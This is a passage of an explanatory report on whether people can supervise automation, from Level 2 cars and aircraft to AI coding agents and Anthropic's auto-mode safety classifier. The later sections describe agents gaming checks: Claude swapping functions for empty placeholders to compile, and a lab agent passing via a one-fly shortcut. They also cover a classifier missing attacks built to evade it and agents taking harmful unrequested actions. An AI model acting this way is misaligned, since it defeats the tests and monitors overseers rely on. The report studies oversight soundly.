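For failures that leave a person time to act, the quantity that matters is again *f* × *q*, the failure rate times the chance that the person fails to make the rescue. The table uses invented values, and its last column assumes a driver who uses the automation for 300 hours a year.

| Failures (*f*) | Rescues missed (*q*) | Unrescued failures per million hours | One driver meets a failure |
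|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Three times a year |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 50 | 20 | Every 3 years |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 10 | 10 | Every 33 years |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 4 | 2.5 | Every 333 years |

The systems in the first and third rows are equally safe, although the first fails 100 times as often. Its driver gets regular practice and nearly always copes, while the driver of the third will probably meet at most one failure in a lifetime and has a one in ten chance of missing it if it happens.

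Making a system ten times as reliable helps only if *q* rises less than tenfold. Between the first and second rows *q* rises twentyfold, so unrescued failures become more common. After that it rises more slowly. By the last row, unrescued failures are a quarter as common as in the first, even though the supervisor is 250 times as likely to fail. Unrescued failures must eventually become rarer as the system improves, because *q* cannot go above 1. The dangerous stage comes earlier, when a system works well enough for people to stop checking it but still fails fairly often.

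Severity can change the ranking. If *s* is the average harm from an unrescued failure, the harm per hour is *f* × *q* × *s*. Suppose the first system works only in traffic at 60 km/h and the last at 130 km/h, and that harm is proportional to crash energy, which grows with the square of speed. An unrescued failure of the last system then does 4.7 times as much harm, and the last system does about 17% more harm per hour than the first. But it covers more than twice the distance per hour, so its harm per kilometre is 46% lower.

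Real records also show that events can become less frequent but more severe on average. In 2025 the worldwide airline accident rate fell to 1.32 per million flights, but deaths rose to 394, largely because of two major accidents, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. A rise in average severity can also be harmless. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026) reports that packages of crash-avoidance features reduced insurance claims by up to 39% but raised the average cost of a claim, partly because sensors are expensive to replace and partly because the features had prevented many of the cheap, low-speed crashes. With 39% fewer claims, the average cost would have to rise by 64% before insurers paid out more in total.

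The hardest number to find is *q*, because a more reliable system gives fewer chances to observe how well its backup works. A manufacturer would need a million hours of driving to observe 100 real rescue attempts with the system in the third row. Simulators can provide attempts much faster, but the participants know that something is likely to happen.

### Laboratory evidence on recovery

Experiments can at least show whether *q* tends to rise as the automation does more of the work. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make a decision. When the program failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide by themselves. The loss of awareness depended strongly on how much control people had kept before the failure, and they lost less under intermediate automation than under full automation.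 Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from actively working through the problem to passively receiving an answer.

Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this pattern more broadly in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the versions of automation in each experiment by degree of automation. A version ranked higher if it did more at a given stage of the work, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. They correlated this ranking with people's performance, on a scale from −1 (more automation always went with worse performance) to +1 (always better).

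When the automation worked, the average correlation between degree of automation and performance was +0.51 across 16 experiments. When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, the correlation was −0.34 across nine experiments. The correlation with situation awareness was −0.29. Wickens had named this trade-off the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls harder. The analysis recorded a difference only where the original experiment had found it statistically significant, so real effects in small experiments could count as zero.

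The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. But only two of the six measured recovery, so the −0.90 is an average of two results. That is weak support for a general rule that the machine should analyse and the person should decide.

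### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubted that any of this applies to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Just two tested professionals on work similar to their own, one with air traffic controllers and the other with airline pilots. Of those two, only the controller experiment measured recovery, and it found no significant effect.

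Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, ran their own test in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight licensed crews followed operating procedures by hand and with three versions of a computerised system that did progressively more of the work. During each run, a valve failed to close. They reported that the crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, while the lumberjack prediction was that it would fall. Automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure.

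Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The valve failed, while the automation the crews were using kept working.
- The measure of awareness asked how important various readings were, which an experienced operator might know without knowing their current values.
- Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings, which did fit the lumberjack effect.
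- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and recovery.

The objection about the valve matters most for choosing a backup, because a fault in the plant puts the person in a different position from a fault in the automation. An operator whose procedure system still works has help with the fault, whereas the pilots of Air France 447 lost the autopilot and the airspeed readings together. The nuclear experiment suggests that automation need not hurt professionals when the fault is in the plant, but it offers little information about faults in the automation.

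With so few crews, the study could also easily have missed a moderate loss in recovery, so the lack of an effect is hard to interpret. The finding on awareness is a positive result, but it depends on the disputed measure. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe three other control-room studies. In one, people handled routine work more efficiently with automated procedures and recovered no worse from failures, but most participants were engineers working alone. In another, automation started up a simulated plant from cold and took it to half power, and crews stepped in when systems failed. The researchers identified 17 episodes in which crews had probably lost track of the process, but did not find the expected decline in performance.

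In the remaining study, the researchers tried to rank six realistic scenarios by how automated they were, but almost any ranking was possible, depending on whether they counted controllers, protective devices or the operators' manual work. Some airlines had likewise given their pilots a fixed ladder of automation levels and later dropped it, because crews combine autopilot, autothrottle and flight director in ways that do not fit one. "More automation" is too vague to predict what a particular failure would take away from the person, so a designer should ask that directly.

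Wickens and colleagues accepted that how far the effect applies to real work remains an open question. Designers should expect recovery to suffer, given the laboratory evidence, especially when the person has other tasks and the automation itself fails, but that evidence doesn't establish a value of *q* for any real system.

### What insurance claims and crash reports show

A system's overall record reflects both the failures that people recovered from and those that never happened, so in principle it can answer questions that experiments on recovery cannot. For Level 2 cars, the most thorough records come from IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which collects claims from insurers covering 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States.

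IIHS (2024) summarised HLDI's results for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues and 2013–17 BMWs and Minis. Claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8% lower for Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and 13% lower for the BMWs and Minis. With adaptive cruise control added, claims were 25% lower for the BMWs and Minis. Adding lane centering, which turns cruise control into Level 2 automation, did not significantly reduce claims further for either group. HLDI had earlier concluded from its first data on ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, that the system was preventing crashes, but had called for more research into how.

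Insurance claims do not show whether the automation was on or what kind of road the crash happened on. If people use Level 2 for 10% of their driving and it prevents 30% of crashes during that driving, total crashes fall by only 3%, which is hard to detect among the many minor car-park collisions. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore looked at police-reported crashes of the kinds that Level 2 might prevent, and separated motorways and similar roads from slower ones. The table compares Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist with Rogues that had only emergency braking for rear-end crashes, and with Rogues that had only lane departure prevention for lane departures.

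| Type of crash | Road | Crash rate with ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | Motorways and similar | 26% lower |
| Rear-end | Limit of 35 mph or less | 43% lower |
| Lane departure | Motorways and similar | 25% lower |
| Lane departure | Motorways and similar, in the dark | 43% lower |
| Lane departure | Limit of 35 mph or less | 31% lower |

Something about these cars or their owners other than the system probably explains much of this large apparent benefit, because the reductions were greater on slow roads, where drivers would rarely have had the system on. Better headlights are one possible explanation. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them, which would fit the large difference in the dark. BMW's system had no significant effect on lane departures. Cicchino found no convincing evidence that Level 2 prevents crashes.

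She did not show that the system causes crashes either. We cannot tell from these records whether it does nothing or prevents some crashes and causes as many others. The cars are also old, and newer systems may do better or worse.

The clearest benefit in these data came from emergency braking, where the person drives and the machine steps in if the person fails. Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. A machine makes a good backup because boredom doesn't affect it, and the driver stays in practice by driving.

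### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Airbus divides commercial jets into four generations. The third brought electronic displays and flight management computers. The fourth, which began with the A320 in 1988, added fly-by-wire controls with flight envelope protection, in which computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft or banking too steeply.

According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, fourth-generation aircraft have a 91% lower rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight than third-generation aircraft. They had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, with no such accident in the last decade. The difference for all fatal accidents is smaller. Airbus's data up to 2013, as reported in Aerossurance's *Airbus Report*, put the fourth generation's fatal accident rate at half the third's. Aerossurance noted that aircraft were still running off runways about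 as often as before.

Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of all fourth-generation flights in 2025, according to its *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°*. The comparison also depends on how accidents are classified. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened within the last decade, so Airbus must have counted them under an earlier generation or as another type of accident.

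Much else changed over the same years. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers the growth of a safety culture as well as new technology. Strauch also credited better procedures, oversight and training for the decline in accidents. Airlines that can afford the newest aircraft may also train their crews better and fly to better-equipped airports. A comparison between aircraft generations doesn't separate the effect of technology from these other factors.

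Even if the technology deserves most of the credit, the result does not show that pilots have become better at taking over, because accident rates also fall when pilots have fewer failures to handle. Envelope protection mostly backs up the pilot, much as emergency braking backs up the driver. Air France 447, a fourth-generation aircraft, stalled after a single fault removed both the autopilot and the protection. That accident is consistent with the fleet's record, because such faults are rare and the fleet makes millions of flights a year.

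### Google's decision to remove the driver

Car companies looking at the same problem have made different choices about the driver. The table shows where each option stood in late 2026.

| Option | Hazard seconds away | If the person doesn't respond | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 with a driver-facing camera | Driver, with emergency braking as a backup | The car gives escalating warnings, then slows down or stops | Widely on sale |
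| Level 3 | Car | The car stops by itself | No passenger car in production |
| Level 4 | Car | Nobody has to respond | Robotaxis in some cities |

Google once planned to sell a system that would drive on motorways while a person supervised. In *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the Google project that later became Waymo explained why it dropped the plan. In autumn 2012, the project lent automated Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the motorway part of their commutes. These employees promised in writing to pay attention all the time, and they knew a camera was filming them. They found their commutes less tiring, and one had energy left to exercise and cook dinner. But they stopped watching the road. One turned round to search the back seat for a laptop while the car was travelling at 65 mph.

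Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) includes a later account from Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik. Videos of the tests showed people sleeping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph. Krafcik's main concern was that such drivers "have lost contextual awareness" and would find it hard to take over even after an alert. The company dropped the feature within a couple of days of seeing someone asleep. Waymo dated the filmed tests to 2013, so they may have been a later round than the 2012 commutes.

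Afflictor's *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not* reproduces part of a newspaper interview with Astro Teller, who ran the Google division behind the project. He concluded that "humans cannot be a backup system for the computer." That claim is broader than his evidence supports. Google has not published how many people took part, how often they looked away or how many takeovers they missed. The participants also did not have today's escalating warnings and lockouts. The trial did show that a written promise and a visible camera were not enough to keep people attentive, even when they worked for the company that built the system.

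The company also wanted a car that could carry people who cannot drive. It had no cars to sell, so it could wait. It did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix.

Later results favor that choice. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places between 2021 and 2024. Among crashes that a person would normally report to the police, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

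Waymo's overall rate is based on 64 crashes, and the researchers had to judge from each description whether a person would have reported it. Other companies did not volunteer their mileage as Waymo did, so nobody can calculate their rates, and the result applies only to Waymo's cars in the areas it chose to serve. It does show that a machine can drive without a human backup and still crash less than people do. It doesn't show how the same cars would have done with a supervisor, and comparing them with Level 2 cars can't settle that because their sensors and maps also differ.

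Waymo still uses some human backups. Another 25 of its police-reportable crashes happened while a person was supervising the automation. A company that wants to remove the driver still needs someone to watch the car while the company finds out whether removing the driver is safe. Uber's operator had this job in Tempe. Companies can train and monitor these employees and limit their hours, but they can't do that with customers.

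### Level 3 on sale, withdrawn and planned again

Level 3 appeals to carmakers because it gives the driver time, which Level 2 cannot. Audi introduced a traffic-jam system with its A8 in 2017 and abandoned it a few years later, according to Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving*. Honda followed in Japan in 2021 and Mercedes-Benz in Germany in 2022, both with systems for slow motorway traffic. St. John and Householder (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'*, that by October 2026 no passenger car in production let its driver look away. Carmakers had discontinued the earlier small rollouts.

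Low speed was a sensible place to start because it shortens the stopping distance and makes a crash less severe. These systems therefore did well on the questions of speed and safe stopping. They probably did worse commercially, because a feature that works only in motorway traffic jams is expensive and frees little of most owners' time.

General Motors plans to start at higher speeds, with an eyes-off version of Super Cruise on the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid told St. John and Householder that a group of companies is aiming for the same year for motorway speeds. He expects people to be more willing to pay once they can do something else in the car, and carmakers want the subscription income. Tyson Becker, GM's head of autonomous vehicle strategy, describes a system safe enough for the driver to watch a film or take a meeting.

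GM is preparing for takeovers by having volunteers in a simulator play *Candy Crush*, a phone game that holds their attention well, and then interrupting them. It records their gaze, their heart rate, and how many seconds they need to take full control. GM also wants drivers not to take over when the car can handle the situation, because an unnecessary takeover replaces a working system with a distracted person.

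These tests can show how much warning an absorbed but alert driver needs. They are less informative about an owner who has dozed off, or who has not been asked to take over for a year. Safety then depends on whether the car can stop by itself without causing another crash, which at motorway speed requires detecting trouble hundreds of metres ahead. If GM can show that its car does this reliably, the driver is needed mostly to keep the car from blocking the road, and a fairly high *q* is tolerable. Otherwise, no amount of simulator testing will make the driver a dependable substitute. Abuelsamid said that little regulation governs these systems in the United States and that carmakers are seeking approval state by state, so it is not yet clear where GM will be able to offer the feature.

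### The case for camera-supervised Level 2

Companies that tried Level 3 are expanding Level 2. Audi's Q9 offers hands-free driving at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) on approved motorways in the United States, Canada and Germany. A camera monitors the driver, and the car stops itself if the driver ignores its warnings. Mercedes will offer a similar hands-free system to some customers in California from December 2026 and introduce it across the United States in spring 2027, according to DeMattia in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

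This option is available now and makes long drives less tiring, as Google's volunteers found. Unlike a Level 3 driver reading a book, a driver watching the road can also see hazards that the sensors miss. A carmaker can offer this option without first proving that the car can handle every hazard by itself. Some carmakers do not present it as a safety measure. After IIHS published its 2024 ratings, GM described Super Cruise as an enhancement to the driving experience and not a safety feature, according to Claims Journal.

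That description is consistent with the claims data. But a feature sold for convenience should at least not make driving more dangerous, and this condition is hard to meet because it depends on the driver noticing failures that set off no alarm. Cameras help only in part, because some drivers on the Gothenburg test track hit the obstacle while looking straight at it.

Level 2 also allows a carmaker to leave a dangerous gap in the automation because the driver is supposed to cover it. Ford's system was designed for motorways, but its cruise control could ignore stationary cars when the car was travelling above 65 mph. A Level 3 car would have to detect them or stay below that speed. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that, after investigating the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB called for stricter performance standards for such systems and better driver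 monitoring. Better monitoring would lower *q* by keeping more drivers attentive, while performance standards could lower *f*, including for drivers whom cameras can't keep ready.

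## Approving and checking the work of AI agents

A driver supervising a Level 2 car may have three seconds to respond to a stopped vehicle. A person supervising an AI agent often has as long as they like, because an agent that asks for permission waits for the answer. Waiting removes the time pressure behind many failed takeovers, but the person still has to look at what the agent is doing and recognise when it is wrong.

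Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and change software. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a bug that makes an online shop charge some customers twice. The agent reads the shop's code and proposes a plan, which the developer can accept or send back. While it works, the agent may show an approval prompt before an action such as deleting a file. The developer can watch a running record of its actions and interrupt it at any time. Finally, the developer reviews the changed code by reading it, running tests or both.

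*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how 17 developers, interviewed in July and August 2025, handled these tasks. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and worked through the plan with it, often breaking a large job into pieces that they could test separately. In the interviews, they talked most about reviewing the results. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because the small tasks they gave it finished quickly.

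### Approval prompts and plans

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, which says users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Until August 2026, its default settings required a person to approve each action. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users granted 97% of these approval requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

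Careful reviewers could also have a 97% approval rate. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes such a high rate as a sign that many people approve commands without reading them.

People may also have good reasons to reject plans more often. A plan describes in plain language what the agent intends to do, so a developer can compare it with what they wanted. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a better one. An approval prompt, by contrast, may show a line of code whose connection to the goal is unclear. Bainbridge preferred checking the effects of actions to checking their sequence, and a plan is closer to the effects.

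Users' settings are clearer evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people would stop a harmful action. The testers worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm.

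Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, in which an automatic classifier decides instead of the person. The classifier blocks actions it rates as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic published the totals and the counts for the two kinds of disagreement between the testers and the classifier, and the other counts can be found by subtraction.

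| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers had blocked the 116 commands that the classifier missed at the same rate as the rest, they would have stopped about 17 of them. They stopped six, so a person who approves actions after the classifier may be weakest where the classifier is also weak. The A330's speed sensors similarly failed together when ice blocked several at once.

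Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed level. The decline among testers resembles the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

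The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably check more carefully. But a developer may also go weeks without seeing a dangerous command, and nobody evaluates their answers. The catch rate in everyday work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment. That number matters because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but would be useless. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action. This suggests that the classifier doesn't constantly interrupt work, but it doesn't show how often the blocks were correct.

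Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August. An agent that does not stop for permission can work longer, and the company says customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Still, the gap between 14% and 89% is so wide that these weaknesses probably don't reverse it for commands of this kind.

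Anthropic's data from real use are less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In addition, an AI model graded the harm.

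The classifier also makes mistakes. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, it still missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it after Anthropic had made improvements. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. The person, who may not have been following the agent's work, then has to take over just after it has proposed several doubtful actions.

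Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment, in which even testers early in a session missed more than four in five dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense if the person has only a few important decisions and enough information to judge each one, as when reviewing a plan. Anthropic did not test whether people do better under those conditions.

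### Why experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Six months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had examined how people's supervision changes with experience. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.

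Anthropic concludes that experienced users have found a better way to supervise, which is to let the agent work and step in when it needs correcting. It takes their higher interruption rate as a sign that they are actively monitoring the agent. Its later experiment gives some support to this way of supervising. If people catch few dangerous commands at approval prompts, they lose little protection by giving up the prompts and can use the time to check something else.

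The same figures also fit automation complacency. New users can refuse an action at the prompt, but users who have switched the prompts off have to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described the finding less favourably, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

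Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks that need more correction, and new users may approve each action only because that was the default. Heavy users may also have supervised differently than occasional users from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February must have averaged about five a day.

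People's reasons for interrupting Claude give a rough idea of what they notice. In 32% of cases, they wanted to supply missing technical context or correct something. In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Others already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. The corrections show that people catch some errors, but counting interruptions can't show how many they miss.

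Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers rarely watch agents closely. They glanced at the agent's reasoning, if they looked at all, and often suspected a problem because a run or conversation had gone on unusually long. The interviews covered a few people doing small tasks in 2025, so practice may have changed. But the findings are consistent with the idea that supervisors step in when the work visibly stalls or goes off course, and would miss a mistake that looks like normal progress.

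An agent can take on part of the burden by asking for help. In the February study, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Like a car's takeover requests, these questions direct the person's attention to a particular decision. They also have the same weakness, since an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

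### How much there is to watch

The complete record of an agent's work can be too long to follow. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take about half an hour, probably longer than many people would need to look up the answer.

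Passi, a co-author of the study of the 17 developers, and Singh argue that a pause button helps only if the user can tell when to press it. They want agents to display the few signs that reveal a serious problem, and they found an example in a computational biology lab that was testing agents on routine research tasks.

One task was to work out from video when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something went wrong before the agent began to label the steps. The researcher could check this at a glance because he knew how flies walk.

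The plot could not reveal every error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them will shift every label by one video frame if it doesn't adjust for this. The program still runs and the lines in the plot still alternate. A good display makes some errors obvious but leaves others hidden, so its designer has to know which errors matter most.

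### Missing defects in finished code

Reviewing finished work should be easier than watching a run, because the code no longer changes and the reviewer can test it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this. The 36 participants, who all had at least basic Python skills, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, the code passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

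In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this. A participant could expose the bug by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result (39%). The table shows how far they got.

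| Step | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these steps. The biggest drop was from checking at all to checking something relevant. Many people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code, without considering what might be wrong with it. In five cases the participant had evidence of the defect on the screen but did not realise what it meant, like the drivers on the Gothenburg track who hit an obstacle they were looking at.

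Participants were usually confident in the code even when they had failed to fix the defect, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of those 43 cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, since these were higher on tasks where they caught a defect than on those where they missed one. They also spent longer on the tasks where they caught one, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect.

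Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though these percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Finding agents' mistakes therefore seems to depend more on programming skill than on frequent use of agents, so programmers who lose skill could become worse at reviewing code as well as writing it.

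Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure. They fixed only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, though those 11 cases came from six people.

When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round of three tasks, participants fixed 39% of the defects. If the failure had given them a brief boost, detection should have returned to about that level once the boost wore off. It fell to 9% instead, which is a reason for extra caution. Much of the difference may be due to chance, or the people in that group may have been weaker reviewers.

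Feedback on their own work seems to have helped more. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it, mainly because they recognised the evidence more often. But by then they also had more practice and knew that the tasks might contain traps. Their confidence hardly changed.

The overall figure of 39% applies only to these defects. Participants fixed nine of 12 defects in the refund task but only one of 12 in a timetable task where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Some said they checked less because nothing important was at stake. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and people who expect errors to be rarer than that may look less carefully.

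### The shortcuts developers use

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often checked an agent's work without reading the code. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. When developers knew too little to judge the code, they tended to trust it. One developer, who had been learning the programming language Go for less than a month, released a feature written in Go and said that the lines "looked legit".

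Developers have good reason to save effort, because an agent asked to correct one thing may also change other parts of the code, and they feel they have to review everything again. They also adjusted their checking to the job. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Another read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how the code behaved.

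The silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues all passed the supplied checks, which shows the weakness of relying on tests. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues tried to avoid such problems by giving the same request to two different agents and trusting the result more if they agreed. That should catch an error only one agent makes, but it gives false reassurance if both misunderstand the request in the same way.

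An agent can reach a correct result by a faulty method. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh visited, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated the averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent them all. This fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached it. With another set of flies, the same method could have given a wrong answer.

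### Checking half a million lines

Some agents now produce far more work than anyone could read. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the busiest times.

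At an assumed but fairly quick pace of 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,340 hours, or 33 forty-hour weeks, to review the original code. The port added just over a million lines, which would take another 2,500 hours. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and 195 people would have had to read at the same time to keep up. Sumner could not have meaningfully approved each change, even if he had never got tired or bored.

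Sumner supervised the process instead. He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. During the run he read samples of the output, and when he saw a recurring fault, he changed the instructions causing it. For instance, when he asked for code that would compile (meaning the computer could turn it into a working program), Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He added a rule telling the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation.

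These reviewers were also copies of Claude. At least two of them examined each change without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and they were told to look for reasons it was wrong. They caught some serious memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. But a reviewer based on the same model may share the writer's blind spots, so two of them provide less assurance than two independent checks.

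Bun's existing tests were more independent. The roughly 60,000 tests made well over a million checks, and they could run unchanged on the new version because they were written in a third language. Sumner merged the port only after every test had passed on every supported type of computer, and he confirmed that the tests were really running. He also compared many parts of the old and new code himself.

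The port still introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed. In one, a necessary step sat inside a check that Rust removes from the program released to users, so the code worked in the version developers use for testing but failed in the released one. After the merge, the team added 11 rounds of automated security review and a tool that continuously feeds unusual input to parts of the program. That tool has led to about 15 further fixes, which people review.

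Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model, so he has an interest in presenting the port as a success. But outsiders could check some of his account. Willison (2026) looked inside a copy of Claude Code in July and found the names of 563 Rust files, which indicated that the new version of Bun was already running on many computers.

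Gergely argues in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a rapid rewrite with AI needs an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely strong set of tests. Bun had both, as well as a working program that defined what the new one should do. New software has no earlier version to copy, so somebody must decide what counts as correct.

One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that people could stop reading an agent's code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests. The tests would then have to cover every requirement that matters, and somebody would still have to think to test cases such as a charge and an equal refund.

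## Taking over from an AI agent

When a check shows that an agent has gone wrong, somebody has to stop it, find out what it has done, repair the damage and finish the work. Stopping it usually takes a keypress. Drivers and pilots must control a moving vehicle while they work out what has failed, but a developer can often leave everything as it is until they understand what happened. They can then finish the job by hand or give the agent a better instruction.

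How much can wait depends on what the agent has already changed. Suppose a developer is supervising an agent as it fixes an online shop that charges some customers twice.

| What the agent has done | What pausing it achieves | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a separate copy of the code | The problem can wait for days | Discard or correct the changes |
| Put faulty code into the live shop | Little, because the shop keeps charging people | Return to the previous version, then issue refunds |
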